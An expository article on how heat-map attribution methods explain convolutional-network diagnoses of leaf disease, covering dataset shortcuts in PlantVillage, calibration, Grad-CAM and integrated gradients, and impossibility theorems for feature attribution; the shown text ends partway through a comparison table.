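# Explaining Neural-Network Diagnoses of Leaf Disease: Heat Maps, Their Validation and the Reasons Behind a Correct Label

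## What a disease label tells the user and what it omits

A leaf-disease classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a leaf and returns the name of a disease, usually with a percentage. Since about 2016, researchers have mostly built these programs as convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through layers of learned filters and produce one score per class. They can be very accurate on pictures like the ones they learned from. *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) reports 99.35% accuracy on held-out photographs, but only 31.4% on 121 photographs from other sources.

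The network gives a disease name and a percentage, but no reason for either. Researchers have tried to supply one, mostly with heat maps, which score each part of the input image by its contribution to the network's answer. It is easy to confuse whether an explanation correctly shows what the network used with whether that was a sound reason for the diagnosis. A heat map can be accurate even when the network relied on a poor reason.

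### From photograph to label

Early blight is a fungal disease that leaves brown, ringed spots on tomato leaves. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, Toda and Okura (2019) ran an image of an affected leaf through a CNN and inspected the result layer by layer.

The network receives the picture as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. It lays a filter, which is a small grid of weights, over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products, then repeats this across the picture. It sets negative sums to zero. The result is a feature map, a grid of values that shows where the filter's pattern appears in the picture. Training starts with random filter weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on labelled pictures. In Toda and Okura's network, some of the early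 feature maps had their high values on the yellow and brown lesions.

Later filters run over feature maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers between the filters shrink the maps by keeping one value for each small block of cells. Near the end, the network represents the leaf as 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells and averages each map down to a single number, which discards information about position. An average of 2.0 can come from seven cells with the value 14 in the middle of the leaf, or from 28 cells with the value 3.5 around its edge.

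Each class has its own weight for each of the 2,048 averages. The network multiplies averages by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is the class score. To turn the class scores z into probabilities p, it applies the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z of class k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

The network gives each class a probability, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Mohanty and colleagues note that these probabilities can be read as the network's confidence in each class. They add up to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. A plant with two diseases still gets one label, and a disease missing from the list of classes gets the name of another disease.

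### Two networks, one answer

A much smaller, hypothetical network shows what the label omits. It keeps only two of the averages, one from a filter that responds to ringed brown spots and one from a filter that responds to the grey paper behind the leaf. Both averages are 2.0 for this photograph. The network has three classes: early blight, target spot (another fungal disease of tomato) and healthy.

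Network A gives the lesion average a weight of 2.5 for early blight and 0.5 for target spot, and gives the paper no weight. Network B puts the same weights on the paper and none on the lesion. In both networks, the healthy class has a constant score of 0.5.

Both therefore compute 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 for early blight, 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 for target spot, and 0.5 for healthy. The exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 152.78, and 148.41 divided by 152.78 is 97%. The two outputs agree to the last decimal. They come apart only if someone changes the picture:

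| Photograph | Network A (uses the lesion) | Network B (uses the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf with early blight, on grey paper | early blight, 97% | early blight, 97% |
| The same leaf, on soil | early blight, 97% | healthy, 45% |
| Healthy leaf, on grey paper | healthy, 45% | early blight, 97% |

A user with one photograph and one answer cannot tell which network is in the phone. Training corrects only errors, so it may not favor one network over the other either. If every early blight picture in the training set has grey paper behind it and no other picture does, both networks make equally few errors.

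Network B is an exaggerated example, and a real network is more likely to mix the two. Toda and Okura picked out the six averages that contributed most to the early blight score over 200 pictures, then generated artificial images to show what each one responds to. Some images were yellow and green with brown areas, much like early blight. Others were smooth purple and blue textures, which Toda and Okura attributed to the background.

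### PlantVillage

Their pictures came from PlantVillage, the public collection behind much of this research. The version that Mohanty and colleagues used has 54,306 photographs covering 14 crops and 26 diseases, one of which is really mite damage. Healthy leaves from 12 of the crops form another 12 classes, for a total of 38.

According to *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015), two technicians took most of the collection's photographs at agricultural research stations in the United States. They picked leaves from field trials of crops infected with one disease and laid each leaf outdoors on a sheet of grey or black paper. They usually took four to seven pictures of each leaf while turning it, then cropped away much of the background and rotated every picture so that the leaf tip pointed up. Plant pathologists in the field supplied the diagnoses and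 in many cases had infected the crop themselves, which is good reason to trust the labels.

The same procedure makes false cues likely. A false cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the data but isn't a sign of the disease. Because each trial had one disease, the pictures of a class could easily have been taken in the same field, in the same afternoon's light and on the same sheet of paper.

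Hughes and Salathé's table of counts shows that the crop is another cue to the label. Every orange leaf in the collection has citrus greening and every squash leaf has powdery mildew, while the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are all healthy. Those five crops account for 14,305 pictures, about a quarter of the total. A network can label all of them correctly by recognising the crop, without using any symptoms.

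The collection is also limited to images of single leaves, facing up, on a plain background. Mohanty and colleagues list this as a limitation because many diseases appear on the underside of the leaf or on other parts of the plant.

### What the confidence score adds

The percentage carries information, but not about the network's reasons. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines a calibrated model as one that is right as often as its confidence implies, so seven of ten predictions at 0.7 should be correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Networks A and B could both be perfectly calibrated on photographs with grey paper behind the leaf, and the user still couldn't tell from the percentages which network was which.

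Calibration also tends to fail when the pictures differ from those used in training. Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, trained a CNN on 21 PlantVillage classes and then tested it on PlantDoc, a set of leaf pictures from the internet and from fields. Accuracy fell from 99.73% to 32.05%, but mean confidence fell only to 79.76%. They also tested the network on 490 pictures from seven classes absent from its training. A rule that withheld any answer below 70% confidence stopped 45.71% of them, so more than half were mislabelled as diseases from its training. The rule was a poor filter because it also withheld 37.77% of the answers on known classes.

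Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a network's confidence, divides every class score by the same number before the softmax step. Xiang and colleagues set that number to 1.54 using 199 labelled PlantDoc pictures. The calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.48 to 0.37, which is still bad. Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*, got much better results with grape leaves, where the error of two networks fell from about 0.3 to about 0.04. Scaling can therefore give growers a more accurate percentage, which is better than an inflated one, but it doesn't change the order of the classes, so every label stays the same, including the wrong ones. Dividing the scores of Networks A and B by 1.54 lowers the confidence of both from 97% to 89%, and the two networks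 still agree exactly.

A model can also be wrong with very high confidence on images similar to its training data. The 120-class plant-health model in *CropCop* (2026) made 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 95% on its own internal test set, 18 of them above 99%.

### What a plant pathologist would cite

A person who diagnoses early blight can point to the symptoms that support the diagnosis. *Foliar Diseases of Tomato*, a University of Kentucky fact sheet by Gauthier, Spry and Graham, describes small brown-black spots, round to elliptical, with concentric rings. The spots grow to as much as half an inch, the tissue around them may turn yellow, and they appear first on older leaves close to the ground. Septoria leaf spot also starts on the lower leaves, and its roundish spots often have a yellow halo too. But they stay under a quarter of an inch, with tan to grey centres and dark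 margins, and become dotted with tiny black structures that produce the fungus's spores.

Those black dots are a sign of the disease, which is stronger evidence than a symptom. Beckerman and Creswell, in *Symptoms and Signs for Plant Problem Diagnosis*, define symptoms as changes in the plant, such as yellowing or wilting, and signs as visible evidence of the cause itself, such as spores or insect eggs. They warn against diagnosing from symptoms alone, since drought, a boring insect and root rot can all make a plant wilt. A classifier that works from a small picture is at a disadvantage because fine details can be lost. A leaflet 7 centimetres long that fills a 224-pixel frame gets about three pixels per millimetre, so the black dots of Septoria may well not be visible.

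Some diseases look alike however good the picture is. Target spot begins as pinpoint dark lesions that look nearly identical to the early lesions of bacterial spot, according to the University of Florida's extension service, UF/IFAS. Later it develops rings, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that telling it from early blight can then take a microscope. Unrelated fungi cause target spot and early blight but damage the leaf in a similar way.

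The same resemblances affect CNNs. The averages that raised the early blight score in Toda and Okura's network also somewhat raised the scores for target spot and bacterial spot, but lowered the Septoria leaf spot score or had little effect on it. The classifier in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) erred mostly by labelling a few Septoria leaves as early blight, which the paper attributes to partly overlapping lesion features in field conditions.

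A photograph of one leaf also omits most of what a pathologist would examine, including the leaf's position on the plant, the stem, the roots and the neighbouring plants. PNW Handbooks' *Disease Diagnosis and Management*, a guide from the American Pacific Northwest, cautions that a portion of a plant may not show the real problem. When the visible evidence is not enough, the sample goes to a laboratory. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Plant Pathology* (2021) teaches that most plant disease diagnoses need a sample for confirmation. Laboratories can use a microscope, or test for the pathogen's proteins (ELISA) or genetic material (PCR). For a pair like early blight and target spot, the most defensible output from a photograph may therefore be "one of these two, send a sample", which a single disease label cannot express.

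### Who needs the reason

How much this matters depends on the user. A grower has to decide whether to act, and some mistakes do little harm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that similar practices control early blight, Septoria leaf spot and target spot, so confusing the three may change little this season. It could still lead the grower to buy the wrong seed, because some tomato cultivars resist early blight but none with resistance to target spot has been released yet. Mistaking a fungal infection for a nutrient deficiency is worse, as Xiang and colleagues note, because it can delay treatment and lead the grower to apply the wrong chemical. The grower can fairly easily check whether the marks behind the label are really on the leaf and whether other plants have them too.

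An adviser, such as an extension officer who diagnoses for many farms, has the harder task of checking whether those marks rule out diseases that look similar. Brown spots with rings are fair evidence of early blight but do little to rule out target spot. The adviser also decides when to pay for a laboratory test.

The developer cares about how the network behaves over thousands of pictures, including ones not yet taken. Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, want explanations partly to expose reliance on background or lighting before it does harm in the field. An explanation that reveals a fault in the network is useful to a developer, but a grower who sees it will probably stop using the app, which may be the right decision.

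### Faithfulness, plausibility and sound reasons

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the network used. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, for example by marking the lesions a plant pathologist would point to. Network B responds to the grey paper, so a heat map that marks the paper is faithful, even though it looks absurd. A heat map that marks the brown spots instead is more dangerous, because it is false but looks convincing and would persuade an adviser to trust the network.

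Both terms describe the explanation, whereas soundness describes the network's reason for its label. A reason is sound if the feature the network relied on is evidence for the disease in the plant. Since the label can be right or wrong and the reason sound or unsound, there are four cases.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | Early blight, from ringed brown spots with yellow edges | Early blight, from the grey paper; citrus greening, from the shape of an orange leaf |
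| **Wrong label** | Target spot labelled as early blight, from its rings | Healthy leaf labelled as early blight, from the grey paper |

Accuracy on a test set distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the usual performance measures give little insight into whether a network learned the intended features or something correlated with them. The top right cell is the most worrying because its results count as successes in every test on similar pictures, but the network fails when the background paper is gone.

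The two kinds of wrong label need different remedies. If a network mistakes target spot for early blight because of the rings, a pathologist might make the same mistake from the same photograph, and the remedy is a closer picture or a laboratory test. If the network responds to the background, the training pictures need to change. Toda and Okura applied two heat-map methods to leaves that their network had misclassified, and the maps tended to highlight the background and the outline of the leaf. They suggested training on pictures without backgrounds or on more varied leaf shapes, which is sensible if the maps accurately showed what the network relied on.

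The line between sound and unsound reasons is not always sharp. Yellowing is a symptom of early blight but also of many other conditions, so it is a sound but weak reason. The crop is a legitimate clue, though growers already know it, and it narrows the list of possible diseases without showing that the plant has any of them. A network might also pick up a real symptom that no handbook mentions, and a heat map that marked it would look wrong to experts. Toda and Okura allow for features that people do not expect, and they ask for careful judgement about whether such features have physiological significance.

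## How heat maps are calculated from a leaf classifier

A heat map shows how much each part of a photograph contributes to a class score. That contribution can mean how far the score would fall without the part, how fast the score would change if the part became slightly brighter, or how much of the score traces back to the part through the network's sums. Each attribution method calculates one of these, and the choice affects the map. Nagasubramanian, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning based plant stress phenotyping*, applied several methods to one soybean leaf classifier and found that the maps for a single photograph could look different.

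Most methods explain the class score rather than the softmax probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A map of the probability of early blight would therefore mix evidence for early blight with evidence against the other classes.

### Covering parts of the leaf

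Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it early on: cover part of the picture, run the network again and see what happens to the output. Someone who wants a full map slides a plain square across the photograph and records, for each position p:

occlusion value at p = score of the photograph − score with the square at p

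The map shows how much the score depends on each covered area. Calculating it requires no access to the network's internals, but it is slow. A square 35 pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224-pixel photograph has 190 × 190 = 36,100 positions, and the network must run once for each, so in practice people move the square in larger steps.

Occlusion has trouble with leaves that have many lesions. If a leaf has twenty and the square hides one, the other nineteen may be enough to keep the score high. Every lesion then gets a low value even though the network relied on lesions. Toda and Okura encountered this problem with their classifier.

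LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several areas at once. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random combinations of patches hidden, and runs the network on each copy. Then it fits a linear formula to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights w form the heat map and show how much each patch adds to the score on average, over many combinations of the other patches. LIME can therefore pick up some clusters of lesions that a single square misses. But the formula is a sum, so it cannot represent a network that needs two patches together, such as a ringed spot and the yellow tissue around it.

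### Following the gradient

Calculus offers a much cheaper approach. The gradient of the class score has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and the entry is the rate at which the score changes with that value. A single backward pass through the network gives all of them. Close to the photograph I₀, the score behaves almost like a linear function:

score(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂score/∂I at I₀

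To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three colour entries and dropped its sign:

map(i, j) = max over colours of |∂score/∂I(i, j, colour)|

This map shows which pixels need the smallest change to alter the score the most, which isn't the same as which pixels produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example:

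f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. If x is the amount of brown on a leaf, the whole score of 1 comes from the brown, but slightly more or less brown would not change the score. The lesion therefore gets a value of zero in the gradient map.

Gradient maps are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the derivative for one pixel can swing sharply between two pictures that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph many times and average the maps:

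SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of the gradient maps of n noisy copies

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The map shows the network's average sensitivity across similar pictures rather than its sensitivity at one exact picture. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because nobody knows the correct map, and they acknowledge that the network might really use the scattered pixels. In that case, smoothing would make the map look better but reflect the network less accurately.

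Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat region. It needs a baseline, a picture x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually all black. The method blends from the baseline to the photograph x in small steps, takes the gradient at every step and averages:

IG for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

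F is the network's output. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the line's length of 2 gives 1, so the brown now gets the full score. The map divides the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline among the pixels. In the experiments of Sundararajan and colleagues, averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 steps along the line usually brought the sum of the pixel scores within 5% of that difference.

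### Changing the backward pass

The gradient comes from working backwards from the class score, layer by layer. At each unit that sets negative sums to zero, the ordinary calculation lets the signal through only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

signal passed back = incoming signal, if the unit was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation maps show edges and spots in fine detail. However, the extra condition means that the map is no longer the derivative of the score, and it is hard to say what it measures instead. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite evidence that the method partly reconstructs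 the input picture and still gives convincing maps when the network's weights are random. A sharp outline around a lesion may therefore come from the photograph and have little to do with the diagnosis.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the score instead of gradients. Each unit j divides its share R among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in. With a for a unit's output and w for a connection's weight, the plainest rule is:

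Rᵢ = sum over j of [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum over all i of aᵢwᵢⱼ)] × Rⱼ

The map shows how much of the score this rule attributes to each pixel. If every layer passes on exactly what it received, the pixel values add up to the score, which is one of the properties surveyed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

In networks like these, the simplest LRP rule gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, as Nagasubramanian and colleagues mention. It therefore fails in flat regions, as the gradient does. Other versions of LRP avoid this problem, but their maps depend partly on how the network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that compute the same output for every input but have different LRP maps.

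### Class activation maps

The network from the previous section averages each of its last feature maps and multiplies the averages by class weights. Class activation mapping (CAM) skips the averaging, so the positions survive:

CAM(i, j) = sum over k of wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ is feature map k and wₖ is its weight for the class. The average of the CAM values is the class score, apart from the constant. CAM works only for networks that end this way. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, replaces the class weights with averaged gradients and so works for any CNN:

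αₖ = average over all cells of ∂score/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Both methods locate the patterns in the picture that raise the class score. Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps also differ clearly between classes.

A hypothetical network small enough to work by hand has three feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. On one diseased leaf, their values are:

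- lesion: [[4, 0], [0, 0]]
- background: [[0, 0], [0, 2]]
- healthy tissue: [[0, 3], [0, 0]]

The network averages each map, multiplies the averages by weights of 2, 4 and −2, and adds the results to get the disease score. Each map has four cells, so the gradient of the score at each cell is a quarter of that map's weight.

| | Lesion | Background | Healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the feature map | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
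| Weight in the network | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Grad-CAM weight α | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| α × value of the filled cell | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 |
| After the final step | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Before the final step, the map is [[2, −1.5], [0, 2]]. Each cell holds its actual contribution to the class score, and the cells add up to exactly that score, 2.5. The map correctly shows that the background contributes as much to this network's score as the lesion does.

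The final step then sets the negative value to zero, so the heat map omits the evidence against the disease, however strong it is. If the healthy-tissue cell held 11 instead of 3, its contribution would be −5.5 and the score would drop to −1.5, but the heat map would not change.

Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because it helped the maps locate objects. The error on a standard set of photographs was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. That is a good reason to use the step for locating objects, but a poor one for using it to explain why a network gave a leaf a low score. They also offer a simple fix, which is to reverse the sign of the gradients and make a second map. Here the weights become −0.5, −1 and 0.5, and only the healthy tissue remains, with a value of 1.5.

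The exact match with the score also depends on the network's final layers. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM and Grad-CAM agree at the last convolutional layer if it is followed by averaging and a single layer of weights, as it is in ResNet, DenseNet, and Toda and Okura's classifier. In other networks, such as VGG, Grad-CAM can mark places that the network did not use. Suppose a network has one feature map, [[4, 4], [0, 0]], and gives weight 1 to the top left cell and 0 to the rest. The score of 4 comes entirely from the top left cell, but Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.25 and gives both upper cells a value of 1.

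Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. They prove that it is exact for any CNN with a single layer of weights at the end. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who mostly found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, even though those maps are less faithful.

Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhay and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a variant for pictures with several examples of the same thing, such as a leaf with many spots. With g for the gradient at a cell, and leaving out a common factor that disappears when the map is scaled, it uses:

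αₖ(i, j) = g² / (2g² + g³ × sum of all values in Aₖ)

weight of map k = sum over cells of αₖ(i, j) × max(0, g)

A pattern that fills only a few cells has a small sum, so it gets a relatively larger weight than in Grad-CAM. In the worked example, α is 0.25 for both the lesion and the background. The weights are then 0.5 and 1, as before, but the healthy tissue gets 0. The picture is the same as Grad-CAM's, but its values add up to 4 instead of 2.5 because the negative evidence is removed before the maps are added.

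### Settings that change the picture

Each of the 7 × 7 cells in the last feature maps of Toda and Okura's network corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, or about a centimetre across on a leaflet 7 centimetres long. One early blight spot can fill such a cell, and several Septoria spots can fit inside it. Software enlarges the 49 values to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which gives the hot areas their smooth edges. Earlier layers have finer grids, and Toda and Okura got better outlines of the lesions from them, but the proof that the map matches the score holds only for the last layer. Choosing a layer because its map outlines the lesions well favours plausible maps, so the resulting map is poor evidence that the network used the lesions.

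Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which can never be highlighted in a map that multiplies by the pixel values. Dark lesions have nearly the same problem. Suppose a lesion pixel has brightness 0.1, a pixel of the background paper has brightness 0.6, and both have an average gradient of 1. Against a black baseline they get 0.1 and 0.6, so the paper looks six times as important. Against a white baseline, if the average gradients stay the same, they get −0.9 and −0.4, so the lesion's score is larger in absolute value.

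Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference because it shows no object. For leaf disease, a healthy leaf seems a more natural choice, since the map then explains why the network's output differs from its output for a healthy plant. Toda and Okura used random healthy leaves of the same species as the reference for DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, and warn that the result depends on the leaf chosen. Two leaves never line up exactly, so differences in outline are likely to appear in the map too.

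Selvaraju and colleagues tried square occluding patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and preferred 35 pixels. On the 7-centimetre leaflet, 35 pixels is about 11 millimetres, enough to hide a whole early blight spot or a group of Septoria spots. A 10-pixel patch hides about 3 millimetres and may leave enough of a large spot visible for the network to recognise it.

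The colour of the square also affects the map. If the grey-paper filter in Network B from the previous section also responds to a grey square, covering a lesion raises the early blight score, and the map gives the lesion a negative value. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that lesions count against the disease.

**Colour scaling.** Most software scales each map so that its highest value is 1. The hottest area is always bright red, whether it contributed a lot or almost nothing, so readers cannot compare colours between maps. Some programs show absolute values, which would make the healthy tissue in the worked example look like a third piece of evidence for the disease. Smilkov and colleagues also cap values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map black.

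Scaling can also hide why the network scored one disease above another. Network A weights the lesion five times as heavily for early blight as for target spot, so its Grad-CAM maps for the two diseases are identical after scaling. To see what favoured early blight, one would have to subtract the target-spot score from the early-blight score and map the difference.

### What the mathematics guarantees

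Integrated gradients have a property called completeness. The values of all the pixels add up to the difference between two outputs:

sum over i of IG for pixel i = F(x) − F(x′)

If the output for early blight is 0.97 on the leaf and 0.02 on the black baseline, the pixel values in the heat map should add up to 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this total and use more steps if it doesn't match.

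Completeness constrains the total and not where the values go. A map that spread the 0.95 evenly over all 50,176 pixels would also be complete, and useless. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements:

- A pixel that never affects the output gets zero.
- If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps (linearity).
- Two inputs that play the same role and have the same values get equal shares.

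They argued that only integrated gradients meets these requirements. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. The paper gives four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets.

Reasonable methods can disagree about how much each feature contributes. Suppose the score is the smaller of two responses, 1 for rings and 3 for yellowing, so both are needed for a positive score. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the rings. Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the features, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers, concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

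The requirements also restrict attribution methods more than they appear to. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that, for smooth functions, any method that meets the main requirements gives each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, they bound the remainder by how strongly the function curves. They also show that requiring completeness for every baseline at once leads to a contradiction. A complete map therefore always describes a comparison with a particular picture, so a caption that omits the baseline leaves out what the image is being compared with.

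### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that when a method is complete and linear, a high value on a pixel does not in general show that the network is sensitive to that pixel. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

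The theorems make two assumptions. First, the pixel can vary continuously within some range around its present value, and the baseline reaches outside that range. Second, for any behaviour near the present value, the class of possible networks contains functions that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. CNNs of moderate size easily meet the second assumption.

One pixel is enough to see the idea. Let its brightness be 0.8 and the baseline 0, and consider three networks with an output of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph:

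- The first output rises to 1 by brightness 0.5 and then stays flat. Small changes to the pixel do nothing.
- The second stays at 0 until brightness 0.6 and then climbs steeply through 1. Brightening the pixel raises the output.
- The third climbs to 2 at brightness 0.6 and then falls through 1. Brightening the pixel lowers the output.

Completeness gives the pixel a value of 1 in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the value which network they have. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for any attribution value combined with any local behaviour. It follows that for any rule that turns the map into a yes-or-no answer about the network's behaviour near the photograph:

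specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting its absence.

A user therefore cannot reliably tell from such a map whether the network's output responds to a given feature, including a false cue such as a watermark on an X-ray. In a leaf's heat map, a value of zero on the grey paper would not prove that the network ignores the paper.

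This is a worst-case result over all the networks in a class, and the maps might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten CNNs on each of three sets of small pictures, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. These experiments are strong evidence against reading a heat map pixel by pixel, but weaker evidence about larger areas such as a lesion or a sheet of paper, which contain hundreds or thousands of pixels.

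Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the network. For ten pixels, and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to find more than 90% of real dependences with no false alarms. For a larger question, such as whether the background matters, replacing the background and rerunning the network is a much more direct test than a heat map.

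Later papers respond to the impossibility theorem in different ways. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and give up completeness, which they consider too restrictive. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scores for whole groups of features can work. Group scores suit leaf images, where the useful units are lesions and backgrounds. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the method may still be inaccurate.

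*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no full ranking of the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across them. Networks A and B can be such a pair. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart traces, found an average correlation of 0.52 between the maps of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the maps, but some may come from true differences between the networks.

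### Where, not what

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the evidence was. A hot area on a brown, ringed spot could mean that the network used the spot's colour, the texture of its rings or its round outline. The heart-trace study describes the same problem, in which a highlight on one wave of the trace could refer to the wave's height, shape or timing.

The calculations discard this information. Simonyan and colleagues' map keeps one number per pixel, so it doesn't show which colour mattered or whether more of it would raise the score. CAM and Grad-CAM add up all the feature maps at each position, so the result doesn't show which filters contributed. In the worked example, the finished picture contains only two equally bright cells, and the labels "lesion" and "background" come from knowing what each filter responds to. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method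 does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

Marks on the background of a heat map are ambiguous. Suppose a network measures how brown a spot is, but the reading also depends on the light that day. The network corrects for the light by subtracting the brightness of the grey paper behind the leaf. The paper's brightness has no statistical connection with the disease, but using it improves the diagnosis. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists gradients, LRP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give them weight. A map that marks the paper would be faithful here, and the network's reason would be fairly sound, but the map could look just like the one for a network that treats the paper as a symptom.

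A heat map can highlight a lesion without showing which of its features the network used. A network that responds to any brown patch and one that responds only to concentric rings could produce the same heat map for a leaf with early blight. The first would probably also diagnose early blight in a leaf with brown scorch marks from drought. Distinguishing the two networks requires pictures in which the brown colour and the rings occur separately, or a method that explains the label by named symptoms instead of positions.

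## Comparing heat maps with the symptoms experts see

Most researchers check a heat map by looking at it. They conclude that the network has probably learned the symptoms if the bright area lies on the lesions, and suspect a false cue if it lies on the paper behind the leaf. This check is easy and has revealed some likely problems, but it only assesses whether the map looks plausible. A map can highlight the lesions because the network used them, or because lesions are conspicuous and the attribution method tends to mark conspicuous things.

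### The first leaf studies

Researchers have inspected heat maps by eye for nearly as long as they have used CNNs to diagnose leaf disease. In 2017, Brahimi, Boukhalfa and Moussaoui published *Deep Learning for Tomato Diseases*, which combined a classifier with "symptoms visualization", a phrase from its subtitle. A year later, Ghosal and colleagues studied soybean in *An explainable deep machine vision framework for plant stress phenotyping* and introduced a method designed for diseased leaves.

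Toda and Okura describe this method, the explanation map. It first runs images of healthy leaves through the network and records how strongly each filter in an early layer usually responds. Then it runs the image of the diseased leaf, uses those usual responses as thresholds, and adds up the three most active feature maps. The result shows where the diseased leaf differs from a healthy one in the features those filters detect.

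This calculation does not use the class score, so the map would be the same whichever disease the network predicted. The map is therefore a reasonable tool for finding damaged tissue but a weak explanation of a diagnosis. Nagasubramanian and colleagues later remarked that earlier plant studies had mostly focused on the advantages of such methods.

### Eight methods on three leaves

Toda and Okura made the first broad comparison in 2019. They chose one photograph each of corn with northern leaf blight, potato with early blight and strawberry with leaf scorch, because the lesions differ in number, size and colour. They outlined the lesions by hand, applied eight attribution methods, and compared the maps with the outlines by eye.

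| Method | What the maps marked |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | The main lesion on the corn leaf, but not the many lesions on the other two |
| LIME | Large lesions and clusters, but not small or scattered ones |
| Plain gradient and integrated gradients | Some lesions, with a noisy background |
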